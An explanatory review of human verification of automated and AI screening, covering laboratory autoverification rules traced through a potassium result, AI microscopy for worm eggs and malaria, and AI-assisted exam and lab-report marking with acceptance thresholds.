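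The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI) has published two guidelines on autoverification, AUTO10-A (2006) and AUTO15 (2019). According to Çinpolat (2026), in *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time*, the guidelines cover how to define, build and test the rules, which each laboratory should fit to its own patients. Software should release results only after the laboratory's quality-control measurements are acceptable. Çinpolat introduced an autoverification system at a 535-bed university hospital in Çanakkale, Turkey, and published its rules in enough detail to trace a single result through them.

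### One potassium result

Suppose an outpatient's potassium is 4.9 mmol/L, up from 4.2 six weeks ago, and the laboratory's reference interval, the range that covers most healthy people, is 3.5 to 5.1. The Çanakkale software applies all its rules at once, but they are easier to follow one at a time.

Quality control comes first. Staff regularly run control samples with a known potassium level, and the software checks the readings using statistical tests called the Westgard rules. These can detect a single reading that is far off or a series that is drifting to one side. If the controls fail, the software stops releasing potassium results. The analyser also sends warnings, for example that a sample has clotted or contains traces of the previous one.

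The next rule concerns interference. The analyser produces an index for each of three substances, estimating how much burst red cells (haemolysis), bile pigment or fat have discoloured the serum, the liquid part of clotted blood. Red cells contain far more potassium than serum does, so haemolysis can make a normal potassium level look high. The software holds the result if an index is above the limit in the test kit's instructions, or if the analyser could not determine the index.

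The result must also fall within the range the analyser can measure reliably, and within a narrower range for automatic release. For most chemistry tests at Çanakkale, the release range is the reference interval widened by the total allowable error, the largest measurement error the laboratory tolerates. For potassium, the release range is just the reference interval, so a result of 4.9 passes.

The delta check compares the result with the patient's last one, if that is no more than 90 days old. The software holds the result if the percentage change exceeds the reference change value (RCV):

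RCV = 1.96 × √2 × √(CVa² + CVw²)

CVa is the variation of the measurement itself, which Çinpolat calculated from three months of control readings. CVw is the natural variation within one person. The formula includes √2 because both the old and the new result vary, and 1.96 sets the limit so that about 95% of changes in a stable patient stay within it. For potassium the limit is 14.4%. A rise from 4.2 to 4.9 is 16.7%, so the software holds the result, even though 4.9 is a normal value. It would have released a result of 4.8.

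Since about one stable patient in twenty would break this rule by chance, a failed delta check is only a reason to look.

A critical value is a result that indicates such danger that the laboratory has to tell the clinician at once. Any critical potassium value is also outside the reference interval, so the software would hold it anyway, and the critical-value rule mainly adds urgency.

Finally, the software checks whether the potassium is consistent with the patient's other results. Some blood tubes contain a potassium salt of EDTA, a chemical that prevents clotting. If a little gets into the chemistry sample, potassium goes up while calcium and magnesium go down. The software raises a contamination alert when potassium is above 7 mmol/L and either calcium is below 8 mg/dL, magnesium is below 1.2 mg/dL, or the enzyme alkaline phosphatase is below 50 U/L. It raises another alert when potassium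 is above 6 mmol/L, glucose is below 40 mg/dL and there is little haemolysis. This pattern suggests that the blood stood too long before processing, because cells in standing blood keep using up glucose and leaking potassium.

Both alerts trigger only when potassium is well above the upper limit. The software would have held those results anyway, so the alerts mostly show the specialist why a result might be wrong. They don't catch milder contamination. If EDTA raised a patient's potassium reading from a true 3.6 to 4.8, and there was no recent result for comparison, none of the potassium rules would hold the result.

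A result that breaks even one rule goes to the specialist, who sees which rule it broke. If the laboratory repeats the test, the new result also goes to the specialist, even if it passes every rule.

### Most results, but few whole tubes

The Çanakkale laboratory runs about 270,000 tests a month. The system covered 34 chemistry tests and 27 immunoassays, which use antibodies to measure substances such as hormones and tumour markers. It released 71.1% of results automatically. If that share holds for the whole workload, the system releases about 190,000 results a month without a person reviewing them.

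The share of results the software released varied widely between tests. It released 97.7% of results for LDL cholesterol but only 47.9% for glucose, largely because the laboratory often did not know whether the patient had fasted. It released 23.5% for pro-BNP, a heart-failure marker that doctors order mainly when they already suspect the disease. The most common reason for holding a result was that it fell outside the release range, which in a large hospital often means that the patient is ill.

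Only 21% of tubes had all their results released automatically, so the specialist still had at least one result to review for about four tubes in five. A tube often supplies many tests, and it needs review if even one result is held. By convention, a reference interval leaves out about 5% of healthy people. If 20 tests varied independently, a healthy person would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one result outside its reference interval.

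Çinpolat compared a month before the change with an equivalent month after it:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency tests, median time | 47 minutes | 41 minutes |
| Emergency tests over the 75-minute target | 16.9% | 14.2% |
| Routine tests, median time | 80 minutes | 68 minutes |
| Routine tests over the 240-minute target | 3.2% | 2.9% |

Staff, analysers and test volumes stayed about the same, so autoverification is a plausible cause of the improvement. Times were measured from when the laboratory accepted the sample to when the result was verified. A doctor who needs every result from a tube before deciding what to do may have gained less than these medians suggest.

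### How the laboratory tested its rules

Before letting the software release any results, the laboratory tested it with simulated values at each limit, just inside it and just outside it. The laboratory then used real samples, including haemolysed ones and some with very high or low concentrations. When staff had no suitable sample, they made one by adding an interfering substance or more of the substance being measured.

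The software then ran alongside the specialists, who continued to verify the results themselves. A column beside each result showed whether the software would have released it and, if not, which rule the result had failed. The whole validation took about six months. Çinpolat gives a total of almost 15,000 patient reports containing about 1.3 million results. That averages about 87 results per report, but the system covers only 61 tests, so one of the figures probably counts something else.

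The parallel run exposed a fault in the potassium rule. The laboratory had at first widened the release range for potassium and other electrolytes by the total allowable error, as it did for most tests. Specialists then noticed that small disturbances, such as unstable voltage or a change in the conductivity of the water, were shifting some results slightly. The shifts were too small for the delta check to catch, so the software kept approving the results. The laboratory then narrowed the range to the reference interval.

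As in the Manchester smear trial, people found the errors only because they were still reading what the software would have cleared. The narrower range offers limited protection, because a small shift in the middle of the reference interval would still pass.

The laboratory did not systematically compare the software's decisions with the specialists' for all the samples, so Çinpolat could not calculate how often the software released a result that it should have held, or held one that it could have released. The study is good evidence that results came out sooner, but much weaker evidence for its other conclusion, that autoverification makes results more reliable.

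### What happens when the rules are loosened

*Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination* does give those error counts. An expert panel and several versions of a rule-based system judged the same 20,996 chemistry reports from 20 hospitals. The original version used limits based on expert knowledge. For the improved version, the researchers revised the rule framework and set the limits from the spread of past results at Zhongshan Hospital.

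| | Original rules | Improved rules |
|---|---|---|
| Reports released | 10,394 (49.5%) | 15,511 (73.9%) |
| Released, but the panel would have held them | 203 | 442 |
| Held, but the panel would have released them | 8,997 | 4,119 |

The improved system released about 5,100 more reports and more than halved the unnecessary holds. But it caught only 75.6% of the 1,808 reports the panel wanted to hold, down from 88.8%, so it wrongly released more than twice as many. This is the same trade-off as moving a threshold. Overall agreement with the panel rose from 56% to 78%, but this figure obscures the extra misses because acceptable reports far outnumbered doubtful ones.

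A miss in this table is a disagreement with experts, who also disagree with one another. In *Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results* (Ünlü Gül, Özcan and colleagues, 2022), seven reviewers judged 328 reports that the rules had also checked. Agreement between reviewers and rules ranged from 79% to 88%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.39 to 0.63. Another panel might therefore have counted more or fewer than 442 misses.

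### A model that judges the whole report

Fixed rules mostly check one result at a time, plus a few combinations that someone has specified. A trained model can consider all the results on a report together and learn from past decisions which combinations are suspicious. In *Artificial Neural Network Approach in Laboratory Test Reporting* (2016), researchers at a Turkish university laboratory trained a neural network to judge results the way a specialist did. After three rounds of training, it released nothing that the specialist had refused.

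*From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) describes a more recent system by Zhu and colleagues, which used 6,382 reports with 38 biochemical variables and patient demographics. The team compared three kinds of model by five-fold cross-validation, splitting the data into five parts, training on four, testing on the fifth, and repeating until each part had served as the test.

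The best was a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each learn from a random portion of the data and then vote. Its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, was 0.985. The curve shows how sensitivity and false alarms change as the threshold moves. The area under it is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive report a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The F1 score was 0.91. It combines positive predictive value (PPV) and sensitivity at one particular threshold:

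F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity)

Logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weighted contribution from each variable, reached an AUROC of only 0.742 and an F1 of 0.59. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad suggest that the forest did better because it can use interactions between variables. For example, a potassium of 6 means something different when glucose is very low, and a forest can learn that without a hand-written rule.

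In double-blind operational testing, the system passed 88.14% of reports, and the median turnaround time fell from 89 to 68 minutes. The false-negative rate was 0.62%, but the review does not give the denominator. Assuming a false negative is a report that the system passed but should have held, 0.62% of all reports would be 62 wrong releases in every 10,000. If the rate is 0.62% of the reports that needed holding, there would be at most about seven wrong releases in every 10,000, because the system held only 1,186 of them.

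The review also does not say who labelled the 6,382 reports as fit or unfit for release. If the laboratory's own specialists did, as in the 2016 study, the scores measure how well the model reproduces their decisions, not whether the released results were correct. Specialists judge from the numbers, so they will pass a wrong result that looks reasonable, and a model that also passes it will be scored as correct. Checking the potassium result itself would require measuring the sample again or, if the tube held the wrong patient's blood, taking a new one.

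There is some direct evidence that verified results contain errors people missed. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe a model by Spies and colleagues, designed to detect blood contaminated with fluid from a patient's drip. The model was trained on a very large set of routine results, without human labels, and found contaminated samples that the laboratory had not recognised at the time.

### Reasons, updates and swapped tubes

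When a fixed rule holds a result, the specialist can see the reason and check it. For the potassium of 4.9, they would see that the delta check had failed, and could look at the earlier result and ask whether the patient had started a new drug. A random forest gives a score combined from many trees. Software can estimate which variables contributed most to the score, but that estimate is not a reason such as "possible EDTA contamination". A specialist who gets a held report with 38 unremarkable numbers may have few clues about what to check, and might reasonably override the hold without finding what triggered it.

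A fixed rule is also easier to change than a model. When the Çanakkale laboratory narrowed its limits for electrolytes, it knew which tests the change affected and could try values on either side of the new limits. Retraining a model can alter its decision on any report, including reports unrelated to the reason for the update, so the laboratory has to test the whole model again. Even an unchanged model may need retesting after a change of analyser or reagent, because its inputs have changed. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad recommend adding realistic measurement errors to the data to see how they affect the model's performance. Yesil and colleagues ran such a test on a model that predicts sepsis, using 26 combinations of errors. Performance changed by varying amounts, but the differences in AUROC were not statistically significant.

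Day and colleagues found another problem with retraining in a system already in clinical use. The model had influenced how people classified cases, and those classifications then became part of the data for training and judging its next version. The same could happen in autoverification if a laboratory treated every result that the old model released as a correct release. Repeating the old model's mistakes would then count as correct for the new one. A laboratory can avoid this by keeping a separate set of reports that people have judged without seeing the model's output.

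Swapped samples are hard for both the software and a specialist to detect. Suppose a nurse mixes up the tubes of two patients whose potassium levels are 4.1 and 4.4. The controls are fine, the serum is clear and both values are normal. Even if both patients have recent results close to these values, the apparent change is only about 7%, well within the delta limit. The software releases both results, as would a specialist reading only the potassium. Another test from the same tube might differ enough to fail its own delta check, but only if the patient had a recent result for that test.

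A model trained on specialists' approvals will not necessarily do better, because past swaps that nobody noticed are in its training data as good results. Models built specifically to find swaps have had more success. Seok and colleagues, whose work Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad review, used 246,261 tumour-marker test records and simulated swaps, so they knew which records were wrong without relying on a specialist's opinion. Neural networks separated the simulated swaps from genuine results more consistently than ordinary delta checks did. In a later study with data from three outside laboratories, learned models again did better than conventional methods, though their performance varied by marker and laboratory.

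Real swaps are rare, however, so false alarms are again a problem. Graham and colleagues tested a model for detecting swaps in blood counts, mostly from children, and estimated its positive predictive value at a realistically low prevalence. For one version of the count, this value ranged from 0.01 to 0.67, depending on the threshold. At the low end, a specialist would investigate about 100 alarms to find one swapped tube. With a stricter threshold, most alarms would be genuine, but the model would miss more swaps.

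## Parasite eggs: an expert confirms what the AI found

When AI searches a stool smear for worm eggs, an expert can look at a picture of each suspicious object and decide whether it is an egg or debris, whereas a specialist reviewing a held potassium result sees only numbers. The AI scores every object, and somebody has to choose the minimum score for showing an object to the expert. At a Kenyan hospital, researchers set that minimum well below the score at which the AI alone would have called an object an egg. The expert's check then added infections that the AI alone had missed and removed false alarms.

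Worms that spread through soil infected more than 600 million people in 2021. The infections can cause malnutrition, anaemia and slower development, and most of the illness is in children in poor communities. The main species are giant roundworm, whipworm and two kinds of hookworm. Laboratories usually look for their eggs in a Kato-Katz smear, which is about 42 milligrams of sieved stool on a glass slide under cellophane soaked in glycerol. The glycerol gradually makes the stool more transparent but breaks up hookworm eggs, so a trained microscopist has to read the slide within 30 to 60 minutes.

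### Three readings of 704 smears

*AI-supported versus manual microscopy of Kato-Katz smears* (von Bahr, Suutala and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of reading stool samples from schoolchildren. The researchers collected 965 samples at Kinondo Kwetu Hospital, a primary-care hospital in Kwale County, and included 704 in the comparison. An expert first examined each smear under a microscope within five minutes of its preparation. A portable scanner then photographed the whole smear, and AI searched the images.

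The AI used three algorithms. A detector found anything that resembled an egg. A classifier then scored each object as roundworm, whipworm, hookworm or artefact (debris). A third algorithm rechecked the artefacts for hookworm eggs that had started to fall apart.

In the AI-only reading, the software's decision was final. In the verified reading, the expert who had done the microscopy opened the suspicious objects in a web tool and labelled each one. This took about five seconds per object and a minute per smear, which suggests that a typical smear had about a dozen suspicious objects.

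A smear counted as truly positive if the expert found an egg under the microscope, or if two experts independently recognised an egg among the objects the AI presented. By this reference standard, 122 smears were positive, nearly all with light infections.

| | Manual microscopy | AI alone | AI with expert verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hookworm, sensitivity (90 positive smears) | 77.8% | 87.8% | 92.2% |
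| Hookworm, specificity | 100% | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| Whipworm, sensitivity (32 positive smears) | 31.2% | 84.4% | 93.8% |
| Whipworm, specificity | 100% | 98.4% | 99.3% |
| Giant roundworm, sensitivity (6 positive smears) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Giant roundworm, specificity | 100% | 99.0% | 99.3% |

For hookworm, verification reduced missed smears from 11 to 7 and false positives from 16 to 11. For whipworm, missed smears fell from 5 to 2 and false positives from 11 to 5. The World Health Organization's ideal for such tests is a sensitivity above 77% and a specificity above 97%. Only the verified reading met both thresholds for all three kinds of worm.

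### Why verification found more infections

The expert in Kwale could raise the AI's sensitivity because the workflow had two thresholds. Working alone, the AI counted an object as an egg only if its egg score was above 0.9, and discarded everything else as an artefact. The expert also saw objects with scores between 0.5 and 0.9, and could therefore add eggs the AI had missed as well as reject its positives, which alone cannot raise sensitivity. Von Bahr and colleagues attribute the higher sensitivity to eggs that the expert recognised among these lower-scoring objects.

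The expert's range was wider than that, because the tool also showed any object with an artefact score below 0.95. If the classifier's four scores add up to 1, as they normally do in this type of model, an object could reach the expert with an egg score barely above 0.05. For disintegrating hookworm eggs, the AI alone required a score above 0.99, while the expert saw anything above 0.96.

The formula for checking flagged items must therefore use the screen's sensitivity at the threshold for showing an object to the expert, not at the higher threshold for calling it an egg. The expert rejected many of the extra false alarms that the lower threshold produced.

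The lower threshold could not make up for the lack of an algorithm trained to detect disintegrating eggs. Without this algorithm, the AI alone caught 50 of the 90 hookworm smears, and verification raised this to 55. With it, the figures were 79 and 83. The algorithm thus added 28 smears to the verified reading, while showing the expert more doubtful objects added four or five. The algorithm significantly lowered the specificity of the AI alone, but not that of the verified reading.

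### How far the Kenyan figures can be trusted

Some of the results follow from how the team defined a positive. Manual microscopy has perfect specificity because the team accepted every egg the microscopist reported. The verified reading could not miss an infection that only the AI had found, because such an infection entered the reference standard only after the expert had confirmed it in the web tool. The verified reading's false positives were smears in which that expert accepted an egg and the second expert did not, so a few may have been real infections.

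The verified reading caught 63 of the 70 smears in which the microscopist had found hookworm, and 8 of the 10 in which the microscopist had found whipworm. Microscopy therefore found some infections that the digital method missed, although the digital method found more overall. Infections that both methods missed counted as negatives, and von Bahr and colleagues acknowledge that all the sensitivities are probably too high.

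An earlier study at the same hospital shows how much the choice of reference matters. *Diagnosis of soil-transmitted helminth infections with digital mobile microscopy and artificial intelligence* (Lundin, Suutala and colleagues, 2024) used manual microscopy alone as the reference and reported a specificity of 90% for whipworm. In 79 of the 792 test samples, the AI found eggs of a species that the microscopist had not reported, and people who inspected the images confirmed them. The 2024 study counted these finds as errors by the AI, whereas the later study would have counted any that two experts confirmed as misses by the microscopist.

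The timing of the readings probably explains part of the large difference for whipworm. The microscopist read each smear almost immediately, and the scanner photographed it later, which gave the glycerol more time to clear the stool and reveal eggs. The delay would have hurt the digital readings for hookworm, because the eggs were breaking up. Reading the slides in random order, or rereading them under the microscope after the scan, would have shown how much the delay mattered.

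This problem does not affect the comparison between AI alone and AI with verification, since both used the same images. But the comparison relies on small numbers, with a net gain of four hookworm smears, three whipworm and three roundworm. It also depends on one expert, who did both the microscopy and the verification. This prevented differences between readers from distorting the results, but a less experienced checker might have accepted more debris or rejected more eggs.

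The team excluded 261 of the 965 samples. Of these, 181 had inadequate smears, for instance because the stool contained sand or was too loose. Another 60 had no scan, usually because nobody was available to operate the scanner. Infections were about as common in those 60 as in the rest, so leaving them out probably did not favour any method. But a clinic would still have to deal with samples like the excluded ones, and the reported accuracy applies only to smears good enough to read.

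The results may also be worse elsewhere. The detector and classifier were trained on 388 smears that Lundin and colleagues prepared at the same hospital and photographed with the same model of scanner. In their 2026 review of AI microscopy, von Bahr and colleagues warn that training and testing on samples from the same collection can hide how poorly an AI system works in a new place.

### When people see only the positives

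Only one study in that review reported results both with and without human verification. Verification raised specificity by 29.5 percentage points and lowered sensitivity by 0.9 points, whereas both rose in Kenya.

*Diagnostic accuracy of an automated microscope solution (miLab™) in detecting malaria parasites* (Abdel Hamid, Mohamed and colleagues, 2024) tested a device at two health centres in rural Sudan. The device smears, stains and photographs a drop of blood, then labels the patient "negative" or "suspected". Operators reviewed only the suspected results. The reference standard was PCR, a laboratory test that detects the parasite's DNA.

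PCR found malaria in 112 of the 190 patients. The device flagged 102 of them, along with 26 of the 78 patients without malaria. The operators rejected 23 of the 26 false alarms but also rejected one true case, and the 10 cases the device had missed remained undetected. Their review raised specificity from 66.7% to 96.2% and lowered sensitivity from 91.1% to 90.2%.

In their review, von Bahr and colleagues suggest that people could also check borderline negatives, as the expert did in Kenya. It is unclear how many of the 10 cases missed in Sudan this would have caught, because some of the device's images may have shown no parasites. PCR can detect infections with too few parasites to find under a microscope, and expert microscopists missed 12 of the same 112 patients.

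The device's false-alarm rate in Sudan may also be out of date. A later evaluation, *Evaluating the diagnostic performance of miLab™ for detection of malaria parasites*, found a specificity of 98.98% and a sensitivity of 94.23%, again measured against PCR.

A Nigerian study shows how many infections can be missed when the AI screen is weak and an expert checks only its positive results. In *Evaluation of the AiDx Assist device for automated detection of Schistosoma eggs*, Meulah, Hoekstra and colleagues (2025) tested an automated microscope on samples from children near Abuja. The device is designed to detect the eggs of two parasitic worms (blood flukes) that cause schistosomiasis: *Schistosoma mansoni*, whose eggs appear in stool, and *Schistosoma haematobium*, whose eggs appear in urine.

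The names of the device's two modes are easy to misread. In "semi-automated" mode, the AI is switched off, and an expert searches all the device's images on a screen. The "fully automated" mode is the two-stage workflow, in which the AI finds and counts the eggs and an operator then confirms its output and removes false positives.

Conventional microscopy found *S. mansoni* in 144 of 375 stool samples. The expert who read all the images caught 125 of these (86.8%), while the AI with an operator's confirmation caught 82 (56.9%). The same device photographed the same slides for both modes, so many of the missed eggs must have been visible in its images, but the AI had not marked them for the operator. The AI missed more than half of the light infections.

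The paper reports a specificity for stool of 81.4% in semi-automated mode and 86.8% in fully automated mode. The second figure is probably a copying error, because it and its confidence interval match those for the semi-automated mode's sensitivity. The study's counts imply about 15 false positives among 231 negative samples, or a specificity of about 93.5%. By that figure, the operator's check was better at preventing false alarms than the paper suggests, which makes the contrast with the missed infections greater.

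For urine, the two modes had almost equal sensitivities of 94.6% and 91.9%. Technicians press urine through a filter that catches the eggs, while a stool smear is full of plant fibres and other debris that can interfere with the AI's detection. Meulah and colleagues recommend training the AI on a wider variety of stool smears. In a commentary on the study, Rattanapitoon and Rattanapitoon (2025) also call for more examples of light infections. Showing the operator lower-scoring objects might help sooner, but only if the algorithm had given the missed eggs some score.

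### How much to show the checker

A laboratory can also set the AI's threshold so low that it flags nearly every slide. In Barcelona, Rubio Maturana, Sulleiro and colleagues tested software of this kind on 178 stored stool specimens (*Performance of the Techcyte AI-based image analysis system for coproparasitological diagnosis*, 2026). The AI alone classified only 2 of 31 negative specimens correctly. After an operator reviewed the objects it had marked, the results agreed with microscopy for 28 of 30 negatives and 143 of 148 positives.

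At this setting, the software clears hardly any slides. Any saving must come from showing the operator selected objects instead of the whole slide, much as Genius does for cervical cells. In 74 specimens, the reviewed results also included parasites that microscopy had not reported. Most of these were *Blastocystis*, and experts disagree about whether it is harmful. The software and the microscopist had examined different slides from each specimen, so some of the extra finds may simply have come from looking at a second drop of stool.

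Missing a single egg matters most when there are few to find. Ward, Mohammed and colleagues (2026), in *An artificial intelligence-powered digital pathology platform to support large-scale deworming programs*, describe a portable system that they used in Ethiopia and Uganda. In tests, its AI found 79.1% of the *S. mansoni* eggs that parasitologists had marked. If the AI finds each egg with probability r, independently of the others, then for a smear with n eggs:

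Probability of missing every egg = (1 − r)ⁿ

With r at 0.791, the AI would miss about 21% of smears with one egg but 0.2% of smears with four. The true difference would be smaller, because bad staining or an unusually thick smear makes every egg on it harder to find. In Kenya, 30 of the 40 positive smears that the microscopist had called negative contained four or fewer detected eggs. As treatment programmes reduce heavy infections, more of the remaining cases will be light infections like these.

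In Ward and colleagues' system, technicians accept, reject or relabel the eggs the AI has detected, which the team expects to improve specificity. Adding eggs the AI missed is optional and intended for sessions that prepare training data. The team has not yet measured how accurately the system classifies whole smears, because all 951 smears in the study were already known to contain eggs.

The system is also slower than an expert, taking an average of 12.5 minutes to scan a smear, while an expert takes about 6.8 minutes to read one under a microscope. But a technician can do other work during the scan and can check the saved images after the team has returned from the field.

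## Chemistry exams and physics lab reports: AI marks first, the teacher takes the doubtful cases

At the Kenyan hospital, the expert checked the objects with high scores. In exam marking, the teacher can instead check only the answers with low scores, while high scores count directly towards the student's total. In a Swiss chemistry exam, this rule would have sent a person most of the answers that AI had marked too harshly, but let through most of those it had marked too generously. Laboratory reports add another difficulty, because the AI may be unable to read the equation or graph on which a mark depends.

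### From a scanned page to a proposed score

*Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (Cvengros and Kortemeyer, 2025) tested AI marking on the final exam of a first chemistry course at ETH Zurich. The exam had 46 parts on 15 pages, was worth 60 points, and included multiple-choice questions, calculations, reaction equations and sketches. Of the 459 students, 296 agreed to take part, which gave the researchers 13,616 answers.

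OpenAI's o4-mini, a model that can read images, received each scanned exam page along with an image of the matching page of the rubric, which lists what earns points. For each part, the model returned a score and a short justification.

Teaching assistants marked the same exams in the usual way. One assistant marked every answer to a given part. The assistant went through about the first twenty with the instructor and kept a log of unusual cases so that similar ones got the same points. The instructor then did a brief audit. These marks were the reference standard, and the only ones that counted for the students. No second assistant marked the answers independently, so the study can't show how often two people would have disagreed.

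Some of the model's mistakes came from misreading the page. One student drew electrons as small arrows next to a longer arrow for the energy axis, and the model counted the axis as an electron and gave no credit for a correct sketch. In another part, it gave full marks for an equation whose electric charges did not balance. The assistants also made mistakes. On a question whose answer was thallium (Tl), one student wrote what the researchers read as titanium (Ti). The model gave no points, but the assistant gave full marks, probably after misreading the handwriting.

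### Accepting an answer that scores high enough

The main acceptance rule in the study uses only the model's own score:

Accept the AI's mark if points awarded / points available ≥ t. Otherwise, a person marks the answer.

In one part of the exam, students gave four facts about a nickel compound, such as its number of ligands, each worth 0.25 points. Suppose a student gets all four right, but the model misreads one and proposes 0.75 points out of 1. If t is 0.5, the mark stands and the student loses 0.25 points. If t is 0.8, an assistant marks the answer and gives the full point. If another student gets one entry wrong and the model misreads it as correct, the model proposes 1 out of 1, and that mark stands at any value of t.

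The table gives the results for several values of t. The last three columns compare the AI's marks with the assistants' for the accepted answers only.

| t | Accepted | Marked too low | Marked too high | Mean error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accept everything) | 100% | 24% | 14% | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 59% | 21% | 24% | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 47% | 11% | 25% | 0.18 |
| 0.7 | 33% | 4% | 23% | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 28% | 1% | 22% | 0.13 |
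| 1 (accept only full marks) | 27% | 0% | 20% | 0.12 |

Raising t removes marks that are too low, and at t = 1 there can't be any, since no answer deserves more than full marks. But the share marked too high hardly falls. Even among answers the AI gave full marks, the assistants marked one in five lower, by about 0.6 points on average.

Cvengros and Kortemeyer expect most instructors to choose a threshold of around 0.5. The percentages imply that people would then re-mark about 2,600 of the 3,300 answers marked too low, but only about 300 of the 1,900 marked too high. Overall, they would re-mark 53% of the answers and find about 56% of the wrong marks. The rule therefore protects students from harsh marks but is a poor way to find errors in general, since picking the same number of answers at random would find almost as many.

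One reason is that many low scores are correct. The model gave less than a tenth of the credit to about 5,600 answers, and roughly 70% of those scores matched the assistants' marks. A person would have to re-mark all of these answers to correct the other scores. In the multiple-choice parts, the model's score matched the assistant's exactly for 69% of all answers but for only 57% of those that passed a threshold of 0.5, because the threshold had removed many answers that the model had rightly marked as wrong.

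The extra generosity is small for the average student. At t = 0.5, the accepted marks were 0.08 points too high on average, or about 1.7 points out of 60 across the roughly 22 accepted answers per student. But some students would gain more than others. Examiners in German-speaking universities often set grade boundaries after seeing the scores, so undeserved points for some students could raise the boundary for the rest.

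There are still good reasons to worry more about marks that are too low, since a student who earned a pass could fail. Students can also appeal such marks, although only about a third of those at ETH inspected their exams. As Cvengros and Kortemeyer note, students rarely complain about points they did not deserve. Students would therefore not report most of the mistakes that pass the threshold, and an instructor would have to re-mark some accepted answers to find them. The model also gave three answers more than the maximum mark, and these would pass at any value of t unless the software separately rejected impossible scores.

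The model's scores also varied across five runs on the same exams. Two runs typically differed by about 2.2 points on a student's total, so an answer near the threshold could pass in one run and go to an assistant in the next. Averaging several runs would reduce this variation but would not correct a mistake the model makes every time.

### Comparing a score with the student's other answers

Another rule asks whether a score is surprising for that student. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is from the pattern of scores across the exam. The expected score p of a student with ability θ is:

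p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply it separates stronger students from weaker ones. The "risk" of accepting the AI's score is |s − p|, where s is the share of the credit the AI awarded. The score stands if the risk is at most a chosen limit r.

Unlike the first rule, this one can catch undeserved high marks. If a student with an expected score of 0.2 gets full marks, the risk is 0.8, and with r at 0.5 the answer goes to a person. But the rule can treat students unequally. Suppose the model misreads the energy axis in two correct sketches and gives both students zero. If one student has an expected score of 0.9, the risk is 0.9, so an assistant checks the sketch and restores the points, but if the other has an expected score of 0.3, the risk is only 0.3 and the zero stands.

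With r at 0.5, the rule accepted 85% of the chemistry answers. The students' totals then fitted the assistants' marks better than without a filter, but the share of accepted answers with exactly the right mark stayed at 64%. This suggests that the rule removes few ordinary mistakes, although an exact match is a strict test, since 1.5 points instead of 1.25 counts as wrong.

Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica (2025), in *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam*, combined the two rules on 342 exams that GPT-5 had marked. They compared the AI's totals with the assistants' using R², which is 1 when all the points lie on a straight line and 0 when there is no linear relationship. Without a filter, R² was about 0.85. With r = 0.3 and no minimum score, the rules accepted 81% of the marks, and R² rose to 0.89. With r = 0.2 and t = 0.1, R² reached 0.95,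 but people would have had to mark about 70% of the answers.

One calculus answer shows a strength of the risk rule. An otherwise strong student made a sign error in the first step, then continued correctly from the wrong result. The assistant gave credit for the later step, but the model did not. Because the low score was unusual for that student, the rule would have sent the answer to a person.

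R² makes these filters look somewhat better than they are if the totals include only accepted answers, as they do in the chemistry study. At t = 1, for example, a student with 20 accepted answers will have a higher total than a student with 5, whether the marks come from the AI or the assistants, even if several of the 20 answers deserved less. The chemistry R² rose from 0.91 without a filter to about 0.98 at t = 1, although one in five accepted marks was still too high.

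A model's confidence doesn't guarantee a correct mark either. In *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026), a study of physics olympiad papers, the AI's totals agreed strongly with the official ones, but some of its high-confidence marks differed from the examiners'. The study recommends that examiners check the marks before final acceptance, using the AI's confidence to decide what to check first.

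The simplest filter is to decide in advance which questions people will mark. In the chemistry exam, the model matched the assistant's mark exactly for 80% of long written answers and 74% of short ones, but only 33% of answers that involved drawing on a graph. Cvengros and Kortemeyer suggest that the printed grid behind the graphs made them harder to read. They recommend starting with written answers and reaction equations and leaving graphical tasks to people. This rule is easy to explain to students and does not depend on the score the model proposes.

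### An equation can disappear before marking begins

A physics laboratory report is harder to divide this way, because a student's argument may run through text, equations, tables and graphs. In *Exploring the potential of ChatGPT for feedback and evaluation in experimental physics*, Abreu, Suárez and colleagues (2026) studied reports from a second-year engineering course at the Universidad de la República in Uruguay. In each pair of students, one dropped a ruler and the other caught it, and they calculated the catcher's reaction time from how far the ruler had fallen. After many repetitions, they plotted the distances and estimated the average reaction time and its uncertainty.

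The researchers took a random sample of 57 of the 150 reports from 2025. Software extracted the text from each PDF and used optical character recognition (OCR) to read any text in the images. GPT-5.4 then marked this text with the same 10-point rubric that the instructors used.

The AI gave an average of 7.91 points and the instructors 8.63. The two marks for a report differed by 1.01 points on average (the mean absolute error). The Spearman correlation between them was only 0.38, where 1 means that both markers ranked the reports in the same order and 0 means that their rankings were unrelated. Abreu and colleagues conclude that the AI's marks were not interchangeable with the instructors'.

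That conclusion is fair, but the low correlation may exaggerate the problem. The instructors' average was high and the task produced rather similar reports, so many marks were probably close together. Small disagreements can then change the ranking a lot. The study also had no second set of instructors' marks to show how well two people agree on such reports.

The researchers next compared the AI's comments on each rubric item with the original PDFs. They called a comment correct if it addressed the criterion and cited evidence from the report, superficial if it was plausible but involved no specific check, and invalid if the report did not support it. Many invalid comments concerned equations or figures that were in the report but had not reached the model in readable form.

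In one case, students had calculated the uncertainty of an average. The usual formula divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of measurements, N. The model did not recognise the root sign, and its feedback was that the students had confused this formula with division by N. A teacher who read only that comment might think it was correct.

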